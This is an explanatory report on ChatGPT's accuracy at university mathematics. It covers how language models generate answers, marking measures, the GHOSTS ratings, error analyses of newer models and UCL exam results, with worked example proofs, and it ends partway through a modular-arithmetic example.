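# How reliable is ChatGPT at university mathematics, and how do problem difficulty and prompt detail affect its accuracy?

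## What counts as solving a university mathematics problem?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Users type questions in ordinary language, with or without formulas, and it replies in the same form. It uses a language model, a program that OpenAI trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Within a few months of the release, mathematicians were giving it university problems and grading its answers. Those problems now range from first-year calculus and linear algebra to the proofs of a first graduate course.

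How often ChatGPT solves university mathematics problems depends partly on which language model it uses. OpenAI has replaced that model many times, so a score from 2023 was measured on one that few people still use. It also depends on what the marker accepts as a solution, because a worthless argument can end with the correct number.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. It starts from the prompt, which is everything the user sends: the problem itself plus any instructions or background. From the prompt and whatever it has written so far, the model calculates a probability for every token it could write next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer with tokens x₁, …, xₙ is therefore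 a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a student asks for the derivative of x² sin x, which is 2x sin x + x² cos x. To use invented figures, after writing "2x sin x", the model might give a plus sign a 98% probability and a minus sign 1%. In about one run in a hundred, it would write the minus sign, and the rest of the answer would build on that error because each later token depends on the text before it.

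The same question can therefore get different answers. A number called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and a low temperature makes the answers more alike. Some variation usually remains even then, because tiny rounding differences between runs can change which of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities is chosen.

Long solutions are riskier than short ones because each step adds a chance of error. If each of 30 steps were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole solution would be right 0.99³⁰ of the time, or about 74%. This is a simplification, since some steps are much harder than others and a model can go back and correct an earlier mistake.

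A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it gives its answer. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, software compares each final answer with a known solution, and training makes the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely. Over many problems, this favours habits such as checking a result by a second method or dropping an approach that has stalled.

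Long working also helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token. An immediate answer therefore uses very little calculation. A model that first writes 2,000 tokens of working gets 2,000 rounds of calculation, and each round can use intermediate results from earlier ones. The final answer is still sampled at random, so two runs can disagree. Rewarding a model for a correct final answer also doesn't guarantee that the argument leading to it is valid.

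### Which ChatGPT?

In December 2026, ChatGPT includes several models. The one a student gets depends mainly on their subscription, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The table shows which model students get in the ordinary chat window as of 4 December 2026.

| Plan | Model for quick answers | Options for longer thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Go | GPT-5.6 Luna | Think, which uses the same model |
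| Plus | GPT-6.2 or GPT-6 Sol | Medium, High |
| Pro, Business, Enterprise | GPT-6.2 or GPT-6 Sol | Medium, High, Extra High, and a "Pro" option that runs GPT-6 Astra |

Luna is the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI's December help pages, including its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, list GPT-5.6 Luna rather than the GPT-6 Luna that OpenAI promised to the Free and Go plans in the 7 October entry of its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The help pages are the better guide because they are more recent.

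The newest model for paying ChatGPT users is a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for conversation, which began to reach the chat window in late November, according to *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026). Subscribers still waiting for it have GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as the model for everyday work and Astra as the one for the hardest projects. Within ChatGPT, however, GPT-6.2 Astra is available only in Work and Codex, the parts meant for longer tasks and programming. The "Pro" option in the chat window still runs the older GPT-6 Astra. Students with a university account get whichever models the university has enabled, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*.

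Within a plan, the thinking level is the setting that matters most for mathematics. Instant replies quickly, and the higher levels do more work on the problem before answering. Plus and Pro subscribers have had a slider for this since the summer, when OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it along with the Think button for free users. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that users had largely ignored the earlier switch between models, so many students probably use the default setting.

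Asking ChatGPT for more thought in a prompt is different from changing the setting. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page warned Plus and Pro users that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" would not change its thinking level, and that Instant would not switch to a higher level automatically for a complex request. The current version omits this warning. On business accounts, ChatGPT can add reasoning automatically while Instant is selected, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*.

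The model can also change during a session. When a subscriber reaches a limit on longer thinking, ChatGPT may continue with another model. On the $200 Pro plan, it switches automatically to GPT-5.6 at Medium once the user has used up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. When a long chat fills up, ChatGPT may offer to start a new one from a summary, and OpenAI cautions that the summary may omit an earlier instruction or the exact wording of something the user wrote. In mathematics, the omitted wording may include a condition that a theorem requires.

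ChatGPT can also write a short program, run it and read the result. This counts as data analysis, which has its own usage limit on the free plan. Running code prevents most arithmetic errors in calculations such as a 5 × 5 determinant. It helps much less with a proof about all whole numbers, because a program can test a million cases without settling the general claim.

The statement "ChatGPT scored 70%" is therefore nearly useless without the model, the date, the thinking level and the tools that were switched on.

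### What a mathematics degree asks for

The most familiar kind of question is a calculation, such as evaluating the integral of x eˣ from 0 to 1. The answer is 1, and anyone with an answer key can check it at a glance.

A proof question states the conclusion and asks for the argument, as in "Prove that every convergent sequence of real numbers is bounded." Because the conclusion is already in the question, a grader can't check the answer by comparing its last line with a key and has to read the whole proof.

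Prove-or-disprove questions also don't tell the student whether the statement is true. For example, the claim that if the series Σaₙ converges, then so does Σaₙ² is easy to believe because it holds when all the terms are positive, but it is false in general. One counterexample is aₙ = (−1)ⁿ/√n. The student has to decide whether to prove or disprove the claim before starting, and a confident proof of a false statement earns no credit. An answer of just "true" or "false", though, has an even chance of being right by luck.

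In a counterexample question, the solver is told that a claim is false and has to find a case that disproves it. For example, the claim might be that if AB = 0 for two matrices A and B, then BA = 0. One counterexample is A with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) and B with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Such a pair takes some thought to find but only a minute to check.

Modelling questions start from a situation described in words. For example, a tank holds 100 litres of pure water. Brine with 2 grams of salt per litre flows in at 5 litres a minute, and the mixture drains out at the same rate. How much salt does the tank hold after t minutes? The student has to turn this into the equation dS/dt = 10 − S/20, whose solution is S = 200(1 − e^(−t/20)) grams. To write that equation, the student must assume that the salt spreads evenly through the tank at once, which isn't given in the question. The problem is therefore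 strictly underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information needed to determine a single answer, but students make the missing assumption by convention.

### One flawed proof, three marks

Consider a standard exercise from first-year analysis. A sequence begins with x₁ = 1 and continues by the rule xₙ₊₁ = √(2 + xₙ). Show that it converges, and find its limit. Suppose a model hands in this solution:

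> Let L be the limit. Letting n grow on both sides of the rule gives L = √(2 + L), so L² − L − 2 = 0, and L = 2 or L = −1. All the terms are positive, so L = 2.

The answer of 2 is correct, but the solution assumes in its first sentence that a limit exists, and showing that was half of the question. This gap is serious because the same reasoning can give a limit for a sequence that has none. For the rule xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ with x₁ = 1, it gives L = 2L, so L = 0, although the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, ... grows without bound. A complete solution would first show that every term is below 2 and larger than the one before, since an increasing sequence that is bounded above must converge.

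Three markers could grade the flawed solution in different ways. The first compares only the final answer with her answer key, which gives 2, and awards full credit. Her measure is final-answer accuracy, the share of problems whose final answer matches the key, whatever the working. The second marks out of 10 and gives 5 points for finding the limit and none for convergence. The mean of such marks over a whole test is the average score, which is also what a university exam mark amounts to. The third accepts only solutions that score at least 0.9 out of 1, so she fails this one. Her measure is the pass rate, the share of solutions that reach a set mark.

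If a hundred solutions all had this defect, final-answer accuracy would be 100%, the average score 50% and the pass rate zero. Conversely, a model that writes a flawless argument but miscopies its result gets nothing from the first marker, perhaps 9 out of 10 from the second, and a pass from the third.

Readers also cannot convert one measure into another. For example, if the average score is 60% and the pass mark is 90%, the pass rate could be anywhere from 0% to 67%. It is 0% if every solution scores 60%, and 67% if two thirds of the solutions score exactly 90% and the rest score zero.

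Final-answer accuracy remains popular because software can check thousands of answers in seconds, while a competent reader needs several minutes to check a proof. However, the measure works only for problems that have a final answer.

### Average accuracy and reliability

An average is also a poor guide to whether a model will correctly answer one student's question. A model that averages 80% on a 100-question test might always get the same 80 questions right and the other 20 wrong, or it might have an 80% chance of getting each question right. Asking each question only once can't distinguish these two cases.

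Asking each question five times can distinguish a model that always answers the same 80% of questions correctly from one that has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. The first model answers 80% of the questions correctly in all five runs, while the second averages 0.8⁵, or about 33%, if the runs are independent. If a model has probability pᵢ of answering question i correctly in each independent run, the share of questions it answers correctly in all k runs is, on average, the mean of pᵢᵏ. For an average accuracy of 80% and five runs, this mean can range from about 33% to 80%, and real models fall somewhere between these extremes.

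With the second model, asking again is informative because wrong answers will tend to conflict with right ones. With the first, asking again produces another wrong answer, possibly the same one. If the two answers match, the student may be reassured for no good reason.

Scores are also less precise on small tests. If the questions are drawn at random from a larger pool, a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points on 100 questions and about 9 points on 20. A 5-point gap between two models on a 20-question test is therefore weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is better.

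### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of a test problem or its solution in a model's training data. University mathematics is especially prone to it because lecturers reuse exercises, publishers sell solution manuals, and students have posted worked answers online for decades. The sequence with limit 2 above almost certainly appears on many web pages with its full solution. A recalled proof still answers the question of a student who asked for it, but a score that depends on recall may not predict accuracy on new problems. Testers can write new problems, or change the numbers and conditions in old ones and see whether accuracy drops. However, a test that was new in 2023 may well be in the training data of a 2026 model. ChatGPT can also search the web while it answers, so unless the tester turns search off, it may find the solution to a problem that was not in its training data.

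## Does ChatGPT understand questions that it then gets wrong?

A student can fail a question by misreading it, or by understanding it but getting the mathematics wrong. An ordinary mark doesn't record which happened. The difference matters to ChatGPT users because rewording a question may fix a misreading but is less likely to fix weak mathematics.

*Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023) graded early versions of ChatGPT on a scale meant to separate understanding a question from answering it correctly. The scores are now out of date, but the scale and the list of errors are still useful for interpreting newer tests.

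### The GHOSTS test

The test consists of 709 prompts in six groups, whose initials spell its name, GHOSTS.

| Group | Prompts | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Text | 130 | Solve exercises from textbooks on functional analysis, topology and probability |
| Holes-in-Proofs | 162 | Fill a gap in a proof or a calculation |
| Olympiad-Problem-Solving | 101 | Solve problems used to train for mathematics competitions |
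| Symbolic-Integration | 100 | Find antiderivatives |
| MATH | 138 | Solve competition problems in algebra, probability and related school topics |
| Search-Engine-Aspects | 78 | State a definition, name an object from its description, or outline the proof of a famous theorem |

Frieder and colleagues gave all 709 prompts to two versions of ChatGPT, dated 9 January and 30 January 2023, opening a new chat for each prompt. They also gave both versions 24 reworded olympiad prompts. GPT-4, which came out that March, got a smaller set of 170 prompts, ten from each of the 17 files that make up the six groups. Team members, ranging from people with a master's degree in mathematics to professors, rated all 1,636 answers by hand. A second rater checked only a small random sample, so most ratings are one person's judgement.

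The ratings run from 1 to 5. An answer gets a 1 if it misses the question, for example by discussing differential equations when the question was about number theory. With a rating of 2 or higher, the rater accepts that ChatGPT understood the question. A 2 is entirely wrong, a 3 partly correct, a 4 mostly correct and a 5 completely correct. If asked for the prime divisors of 111, which are 3 and 37, a model would get a 2 for answering "8 and 6" and a 3 for "3 and 6".

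The pass mark is 3.5, rather than the scale's midpoint of 3, because a rating of 3.5 earns half the available credit. Credit for mathematics only starts above 2, and a rating r earns (r − 2)/3 of the total, so a 2 earns nothing and a 5 earns full credit.

Raters also had to give at least one error code to every answer they rated 2, 3 or 4. The table lists the main codes, with an example of each.

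| Error | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Omission | Proving only one direction of an "if and only if" |
| Vague or false statement (one code for a few, another for many or for a serious one) | Giving the prime divisors of 30030 as "2 and many other numbers" |
| Wrong computation | Losing a minus sign when moving a term across an equation |
| Missing step | Calculating the limit of a sequence without showing that it has one |
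| Ignored edge case | Dividing by x without considering x = 0 |
| Unsupported inference | Concluding that a series converges because its terms tend to 0 |
| Circularity | Using the theorem in its own proof |
| Broken rule or misread term | Taking "dual space" in the algebraic sense when the question means the topological one |

GHOSTS sets a low bar for understanding. As the last row shows, an answer can confuse two kinds of dual space and still score 2 or higher, which counts as having understood the question. "Understood" here means roughly that the answer is about the right subject and attempts the right sort of task.

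### Ratings in 2023

The 9 January version averaged 3.20 and the 30 January version 3.29, both short of a pass. GPT-4 averaged 4.15 on a smaller set, where integrals and olympiad problems each have about 6% of the weight, compared with 14% each in the full test. This difference somewhat inflates GPT-4's average relative to the other two. But GPT-4 still did better on the same 170 prompts, with nearly twice as many perfect ratings as the January versions and about half as many 1s and 2s.

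Integrals give the clearest numerical evidence that ChatGPT can understand a question and still get it wrong. The 9 January version averaged 2.51, with a 2 on 70% of the integrals, a 3 on 13% and a 4 on another 13%. So by the raters' standard, it understood the request but didn't give a fully correct answer on about 96% of them. Some of the failures were elementary, such as giving x³/3 + C as the antiderivative of x²/2 instead of x³/6 + C. In other cases it replied that the integral had no closed formula, although every integral in the set has one. GPT-4 averaged 3.50, exactly the pass mark, but on only ten integrals.

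ChatGPT was also weak at graduate-level proofs. The 9 January version did best on the set theory and logic exercises that open James Munkres's *Topology*, and substantially worse on the rest of the textbook material. GPT-4 passed on every file except the olympiad problems and the second chapter of Walter Rudin's *Functional Analysis*. The 9 January version did better than it had on proofs when it only had to name a mathematical object from a description, averaging 4.30. It was also good at recognising the context of a question and nearly always kept to the notation in the prompt.

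The two January versions had similar averages but often succeeded on different questions. OpenAI had announced that the second was better at mathematics, but the number of answers at each grade barely changed. Fewer than half of the prompts that earned a 4 from one version also earned a 4 from the other. The update may have caused this, or ChatGPT's answers may just vary randomly each time it is asked. Frieder and colleagues asked each version each question only once, so their data can't separate these explanations. Either way, a good answer to an exercise in early January was poor evidence that ChatGPT would get the same exercise right in February.

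### A true theorem and a false counterexample

One exercise from Rudin is to prove that if A and B are compact subsets of a topological vector space, then A + B, the set of all sums of a point in A and a point in B, is also compact. A topological vector space is a vector space with a notion of nearness that makes addition and scaling continuous. A set is compact if every collection of open sets that covers it contains a finite number of sets that also cover it. In the plane, a set is compact exactly when it is closed and bounded.

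The 30 January version replied in its usual confident tone that the statement was "wrong in general". Its counterexample used two line segments in the plane, A = [−1, 1] × {0} and B = {0} × [−1, 1]. Their sum is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], which ChatGPT claimed is not compact. But the square is compact, because it is closed and bounded.

The theorem has a short proof. Let X be the whole space.

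1. The set A × B of all pairs (a, b) is compact in X × X, because the product of two compact sets is compact.
2. Addition is a continuous map from X × X to X, by the definition of a topological vector space.
3. A continuous map sends compact sets to compact sets, and addition sends A × B to A + B. Therefore A + B is compact.

Much of ChatGPT's reply is right. Both segments are compact, their sum is the square, and two compact sets with a non-compact sum would refute the theorem if they existed. The rater gave the reply a 2 and three error codes. The code for serious or numerous false statements fits ChatGPT's denial of the theorem and its claim that the square is not compact. The missing step is a reason why the square would not be compact. The unsupported inference is the move from the example to the conclusion that the theorem is false, since the example agrees with the theorem.

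ChatGPT generates each token based on the text before it, so its opening sentence may have made the rest of the answer worse. Once it had denied the theorem, the natural next step was to give a counterexample, but none exists, so it could only finish correctly by retracting the denial.

Two other textbook exercises went wrong in a similar way. One asked for a function on the real line that is continuous at exactly one point. The 9 January version offered f(x) = x² for x ≠ 0 and f(0) = 1, and claimed that it was continuous only at 0. In fact 0 is the only point where this function is *not* continuous. (A correct answer is the function that equals x when x is rational and 0 when x is irrational.)

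The other exercise asked for a proof that the sum of two closed sets may not be closed. ChatGPT chose [0, 1] and (1, 2], called both closed, and said that their sum was [0, 2] and that this was not closed. In fact, (1, 2] is not closed, the sum is (1, 3], and [0, 2] is closed. In both exercises, ChatGPT produced the right kind of object and then simply asserted that it had the required property.

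### Reciting a definition and using it

In its reply to the question about A + B, ChatGPT correctly identified the subject, the notation and what a counterexample has to do. It also correctly called two segments compact, but then said that a square was not compact, even though the square passes the same test. If understanding compactness means being able to tell which sets are compact, this error casts doubt on whether ChatGPT understood it.

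The 9 January version of ChatGPT stated most of the definitions in GHOSTS correctly, though it sometimes picked the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word. For example, it took "closed" to mean algebraically closed, a term from algebra, when the question was about topology. A correct definition is decent evidence that a human student understands a term, because people who can state a definition have usually practised using it. It is weaker evidence for a language model, because the training data contain standard definitions many times over and the model may do little more than reproduce them.

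*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this gap in seven models, using 32 concepts, not all of them mathematical. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but did much worse when they had to use a concept they had just defined, for instance by sorting examples from non-examples or producing an example of their own.

In an example from *CORE* (2025), GPT-4o, for a long time the main model in ChatGPT, correctly restated the Rational Root Theorem but failed a multiple-choice exercise that depended on it. According to the theorem, if a fraction p/q in lowest terms is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, then p divides the constant term and q divides the leading coefficient. For x³ − 2, this leaves only ±1 and ±2 as possible rational roots. None of them works, so the cube root of 2 is irrational. The example comes from exercises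 that GPT-4o had already failed, so it shows that a gap between stating a theorem and using it exists, but not how common that gap is.

Not every error is a failure of understanding. Mathematicians who understand subtraction still drop minus signs. A single slip is weak evidence, and a better test is whether the model gets the concept right across several different uses. Understanding a question is also different from answering it precisely. Someone who understands a question knows what is given, what the terms mean in that context, and what would count as an answer. A precise answer also requires every claim to be true and every step to follow.

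The A + B reply is a borderline case under that definition. ChatGPT parsed every symbol but tried to refute the statement that the exercise asked it to prove. GHOSTS counts the question as understood, though a stricter marker could reasonably say that ChatGPT got the goal wrong.

### GPT-4o in 2025

At the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs for mathematical problem solving*, tried to score understanding as a category of its own. They assessed five things:

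- whether the final answer is correct
- whether any steps are missing
- whether the steps are valid
- whether the intermediate calculations are right
- whether the model understood the problem

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The university part of the test had 140 problems, mostly in optimisation, numerical methods and statistics, from exams and assignments that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has published online.

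GPT-4o got a "high" rating for final answers and for the validity of its steps, and "moderate" for completeness, calculation and understanding. DeepSeek-V3, which has figures as well as labels, scored 64% on understanding, 76% on the validity of its steps and 81% on calculation, so understanding was the weakest of the three. Wang and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous wording and to conditions that a problem implies but doesn't state.

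Wang and colleagues also sorted the university answers that fell short of full marks by their main fault. Of GPT-4o's, 39% lacked justification, 33% were imprecise and 9% left out steps. They concluded that GPT-4o struggled more with formal expression than with the mathematical concepts. This seems to be a milder form of the 2023 pattern, in which the model finds the right approach but doesn't carry it out carefully enough.

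The five-part scoring is a good idea, but these numbers are weak evidence for that conclusion. The list of faults behind the percentages doesn't include misreading the question, so it could hardly have revealed that GPT-4o often did so. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues describe GPT-4o's understanding of applied problems as low, because it tended to leave out implied conditions. DeepSeek-V3, one of the three models under test, marked the solutions step by step. The accuracy figures also conflict. GPT-4o's accuracy on the university problems is 35.6% in the tables, while the text mentions an average of 82% on simple and moderately difficult problems.

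### Newer models

The error analyses of 2026 cover much stronger models, and at first sight they disagree about where those models go wrong.

*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on 63 problems in graph theory, the study of networks of points joined by lines called edges. GPT-5 made very few mistakes on the introductory problems, and those were misstated definitions or theorems. It got nine of the 21 intermediate problems wrong, and in eight of those it chose the right method but carried it out incorrectly. Typical errors on these problems, across the models tested, were miscounted edges and incomplete traces of an algorithm.

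This resembles the result for the 2023 integrals, but the type of problem makes it more likely. Many of the problems call for a standard procedure, so the method is easy to recognise and the main risk is a mistake in carrying it out. GPT-4o classified the errors on these problems, and its list of error types, like the one from UNSW, had no category for a misread question.

Researchers who count misunderstanding as a separate type of error find many cases of it. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) manually reviewed 583 problems, from secondary school to early undergraduate level, that Meta's Llama 3.3 had answered wrongly. They counted 230 errors of logic, 185 of understanding and 135 of calculation, with some answers containing more than one. In 53 cases the model ignored a condition in the problem, and in 31 it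 added a condition that wasn't there. Llama 3.3 is older and weaker than the models now in ChatGPT, so these proportions don't apply to them.

The most informative analysis of a recent OpenAI model comes from *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests GPT-5.5, at its "extra high" thinking level, and several other models on 245 proof problems, which range from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. It then classifies the failed proofs of GPT-5.5 and of Intern-S2-Preview, a much weaker model.

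| Main error | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal or misread problem | 41 | 48 |
| Unsupported assumption or misused theorem | 12 | 17 |
| Faulty reasoning or calculation | 26 | 81 |
| Incomplete or badly structured proof | 2 | 18 |
| Other | 13 | 13 |
| All failed proofs | 94 | 177 |

GPT-5.5 made about a third as many reasoning errors as the weaker model. Errors in the first row fell only from 48 to 41, so they are now the largest group, at 44% of GPT-5.5's failures. Better models seem to make far fewer mistakes in carrying out an argument, but they don't seem much better at choosing the right thing to argue for.

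The first row includes two different mistakes: misreading a condition and misjudging whether a statement is true. Replacing |x| > M with x > M, for instance, misreads the condition because it omits the large negative numbers. For the second mistake, Kong and colleagues describe a model that labelled a true statement false and tried to find a counterexample, although the statement follows from the implicit function theorem, a standard result. This is the A + B mistake of January 2023, now appearing in harder mathematics. Here it counts as a failure to understand the question, whereas the GHOSTS raters would have given it a 2 and counted the question as understood.

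Kong and colleagues made their problem set deliberately difficult by removing problems that strong models solved reliably, so GPT-5.5 would fail far less often on ordinary coursework, and perhaps in different ways. When they checked their automatic grader against experts, it rejected about one in five valid proofs, so some of the 94 "failures" may have been sound. GPT-5.5 is also older than the GPT-6 models that ChatGPT subscribers now get.

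*ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 did not earn full credit on 174 of 400 proofs. Among proofs without full credit from all the models tested, 41% lacked the central idea, 20% set out to prove the wrong thing, and only 5% failed mainly because of an unjustified leap. Olympiad problems depend on finding one unusual idea, so a missing idea is a more likely failure there than in a university exercise based on a recent lecture.

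Human graders are sometimes more generous. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts marked university-level proofs by five models, including GPT-5 Pro. In subjects such as analysis, they often gave high partial credit to proofs that weren't fully rigorous. *QEDBENCH* treats this as a sign of strong conceptual understanding. Partial credit rewards a correct idea in a flawed proof, but it also rewards routine first steps, such as writing out the relevant definitions, and a model can take those steps without seeing how the proof should go.

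## What marks does ChatGPT get on university exams?

The most recent exam marks from human markers come from Japan. In spring 2026, the Tokyo AI company LifePrompt gave ChatGPT that year's entrance exams for the University of Tokyo, and teachers from Kawaijuku, a large exam-preparation school, marked the written answers. ChatGPT scored 120 out of 120 on the mathematics paper for science applicants, up from 38 a year earlier, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). The model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, worked from images of the question papers, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams*. It also got full marks on Tokyo's mathematics paper for humanities applicants and on both of Kyoto University's mathematics papers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam...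 Surpass Top Human Scores*.

These exam papers are hard, but they test school mathematics, so a perfect score doesn't show how ChatGPT would do in a course on group theory or real analysis. Nobody appears to have published results from a comparable human-marked exam for GPT-5.5 or any GPT-6 model.

In 2026, Roberto Serrano of Brown University let his advanced mathematical economics class take the midterm at home. The average was 96, compared with the 60s to 80s in earlier years (Svrluga, 2026, *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*). Serrano then gave the exam to ChatGPT, which solved one problem by the same odd, convoluted route as many of his students, and he concluded that there had been "massive cheating". If he is right, AI answers were earning close to full marks on an advanced exam. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because nobody knows which students used which model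 or how much they corrected its answers.

The best evidence from real university papers, marked alongside students' work, is from 2025.

### Eight first-year exams in London

In *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (2025), Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues tested ChatGPT on all eight written exams from the first year of a mathematics degree at University College London (UCL). The exams were from 2024–25 and had 33 questions in total. In March 2025, the researchers sent each question as text to the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT was using at the time, which is not a reasoning model. Before each question, they included a short instruction to answer like a mathematics undergraduate in a UK exam.

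The researchers collected five complete answers to each question, 165 in total, and discarded the few that broke off early. They copied the answers by hand into 40 exam scripts and mixed these with the students' scripts. As far as the researchers know, the markers were unaware of this when they began marking. The same markers therefore graded ChatGPT and the students to the same standards, which is rare in this field.

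ChatGPT averaged 71.1 out of 100, a low first-class mark in the UK, where firsts start at 70. The 128 students who sat all eight exams averaged 69.1, and the 2-point difference is small enough to be due to chance.

| Module | ChatGPT mean | Student mean | ChatGPT standard deviation | Student standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariable Calculus | 86.2 | 63.7 | 4.9 | 15.5 |
| Real Analysis | 81.4 | 67.2 | 4.4 | 19.0 |
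| Calculus and Probability | 76.8 | 75.4 | 3.5 | 14.2 |
| Applied Mathematics | 74.2 | 69.4 | 3.4 | 16.8 |
| Mechanics and Dynamics | 71.6 | 65.5 | 3.1 | 16.4 |
| Groups and Matrices | 63.6 | 70.6 | 6.5 | 15.4 |
| Logic and Linear Algebra | 61.4 | 74.0 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| Integration | 53.8 | 66.8 | 4.4 | 24.8 |
| Overall | 71.1 | 69.1 | 1.5 | 15.1 |

ChatGPT scored above the students' average in five modules and below it in three. Its best result was in Multivariable Calculus, partly because it answered a Python programming question almost perfectly every time. But it did even better on another question in that module, which involved no programming.

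The average of 71 includes partial credit for answers that weren't fully correct. Walker and colleagues also split the questions into 150 smaller parts and sorted them by the kind of work they required. ChatGPT earned full marks on only about half of these parts. It did so on 61% of the parts that called for recall, comprehension or a routine procedure, but on only 32% of those that asked students to apply what they knew in a new situation or carry it over into another form.

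ChatGPT can also score well on a question despite getting the final answer wrong. When it had to solve a quadratic equation to find the eigenvalues of a matrix, it usually did the algebra correctly but then often got the final numbers wrong. It lost few marks for this because most of them were for the method. The answer would still be useless to a student who needs the eigenvalues for the next step of a problem.

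A first-class mark, like a correct definition, is weaker evidence of understanding from ChatGPT than from a student. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, calls exam performance a proxy for competence and cites earlier research that found students could solve most exam tasks by imitating a known solution.

### Correct mathematics from the wrong year

ChatGPT got its lowest mark, 53.8, in Integration, and false mathematics was not the main reason. Walker and colleagues found from the scripts that it had assumed results that mathematics students usually meet in their third year, which would lose marks. They don't list these results.

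Suppose a first-year exam asks for a proof that every continuous function f on an interval [a, b] is Riemann integrable. This means that the total areas of rectangles drawn just above and just below the graph can be made as close as desired. The expected proof goes like this:

1. Take any ε > 0. A continuous function on [a, b] is uniformly continuous, so there is a δ > 0 such that f changes by less than ε/(b − a) between any two points closer together than δ.
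2. Cut [a, b] into pieces shorter than δ. On each piece, the largest and smallest values of f differ by less than ε/(b − a).
3. The upper and lower rectangles therefore differ in total area by less than ε.

A student who has taken measure theory could answer in two lines. By Lebesgue's criterion, a bounded function on [a, b] is Riemann integrable exactly when its discontinuities form a set of measure zero (roughly, a set with no length). A continuous function on [a, b] is bounded and has no discontinuities, so it is integrable.

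The short answer is entirely true, but it relies on a theorem much harder than the claim in the question and skips the argument the examiner wanted to see. A first-year marker can give it very little credit.

A mark therefore depends on what a course lets students assume, and nobody had told ChatGPT which year the exam was for. If its Integration mark had matched its average on the other seven modules, its overall mark would have been 73.6. But missing context can't fully explain the Integration mark, because ChatGPT had no more information about Real Analysis, which also builds everything from basic properties, and it scored 81.4 there.

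### Why ChatGPT's marks varied so little

The students' overall marks had a standard deviation of 15.1, compared with 1.5 for ChatGPT's. Most of this difference comes from the way Walker and colleagues combined ChatGPT's answers, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT is ten times as consistent as a student.

They created imaginary ChatGPT candidates by choosing one of the five answers to each question. Because ChatGPT had written every answer separately, a candidate with a bad answer to one question was no more likely to have a bad answer to the next. Over 33 questions, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Students' marks don't cancel out in this way, because someone who is strong in one module tends to be strong in the others too.

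If the marks in eight modules are independent and have standard deviations s₁, …, s₈, the standard deviation of their average is

√(s₁² + … + s₈²) / 8

ChatGPT's figures from the table give √151.4 / 8, or about 1.5, which is the spread that Walker and colleagues report. The same formula gives 6.2 for the students instead of 15.1, so independence alone would have cut their spread by more than half.

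The same thing happens within each module, where the mark is a sum over four or five questions, which helps explain why ChatGPT's standard deviations there are also small. Some of the difference from the students' spread is real, because ChatGPT's marks usually varied less than theirs on individual questions too. But this compares one model answering five times with 128 different people. A fairer comparison would be with one student sitting the same paper five times.

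Someone who asks ChatGPT a question once gets one answer, which may be worse than its average. Newer models' answers also vary. In a test of GPT-5.5 and other models on advanced problems, Ruhr University Bochum (2026) reported "significant variation" in a model's answers to exactly the same question.

### Mixing up 40 and 41

One of the UCL questions shows how ChatGPT could have all the facts it needed and still earn few marks. The question used the notation a ≡ b (mod n), which means that a and b leave the same remainder when divided by n. One part was to find a solution of 7x ≡ 1 (mod 40), and a later part was to find a solution of y⁷ ≡ 12 (mod 41).

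The earlier part is there to help with the later one:

1. Since 7 × 23 = 161 = 1 + 4 × 40, the solution of 7x ≡ 1 (mod 40) is x = 23.
2. By Fermat's Little Theorem, y⁴⁰ ≡ 1 (mod 41) for any whole number y that 41 doesn't divide. Here 41 can't divide y, because y⁷ would then leave remainder 0 instead of 12.
3. Raise both sides of y⁷ ≡ 12 to the power 23. The left side becomes y¹⁶¹ = (y⁴⁰)⁴ × y ≡ y, so y ≡ 12²³ (mod 41).
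4. Repeated squaring gives 12² ≡ 21, 12⁴ ≡ 31, 12⁸ ≡ 18 and 12¹⁶ ≡ 37. Since 23 = 16 + 4 + 2 + 1, it follows that 12²³ ≡ 37 × 31 × 21 × 12 ≡ 35.

So y ≡ 35 (mod 41). The numbers repeat modulo 41, but the exponents repeat modulo 40 because y⁴⁰ ≡ 1 (mod 41).

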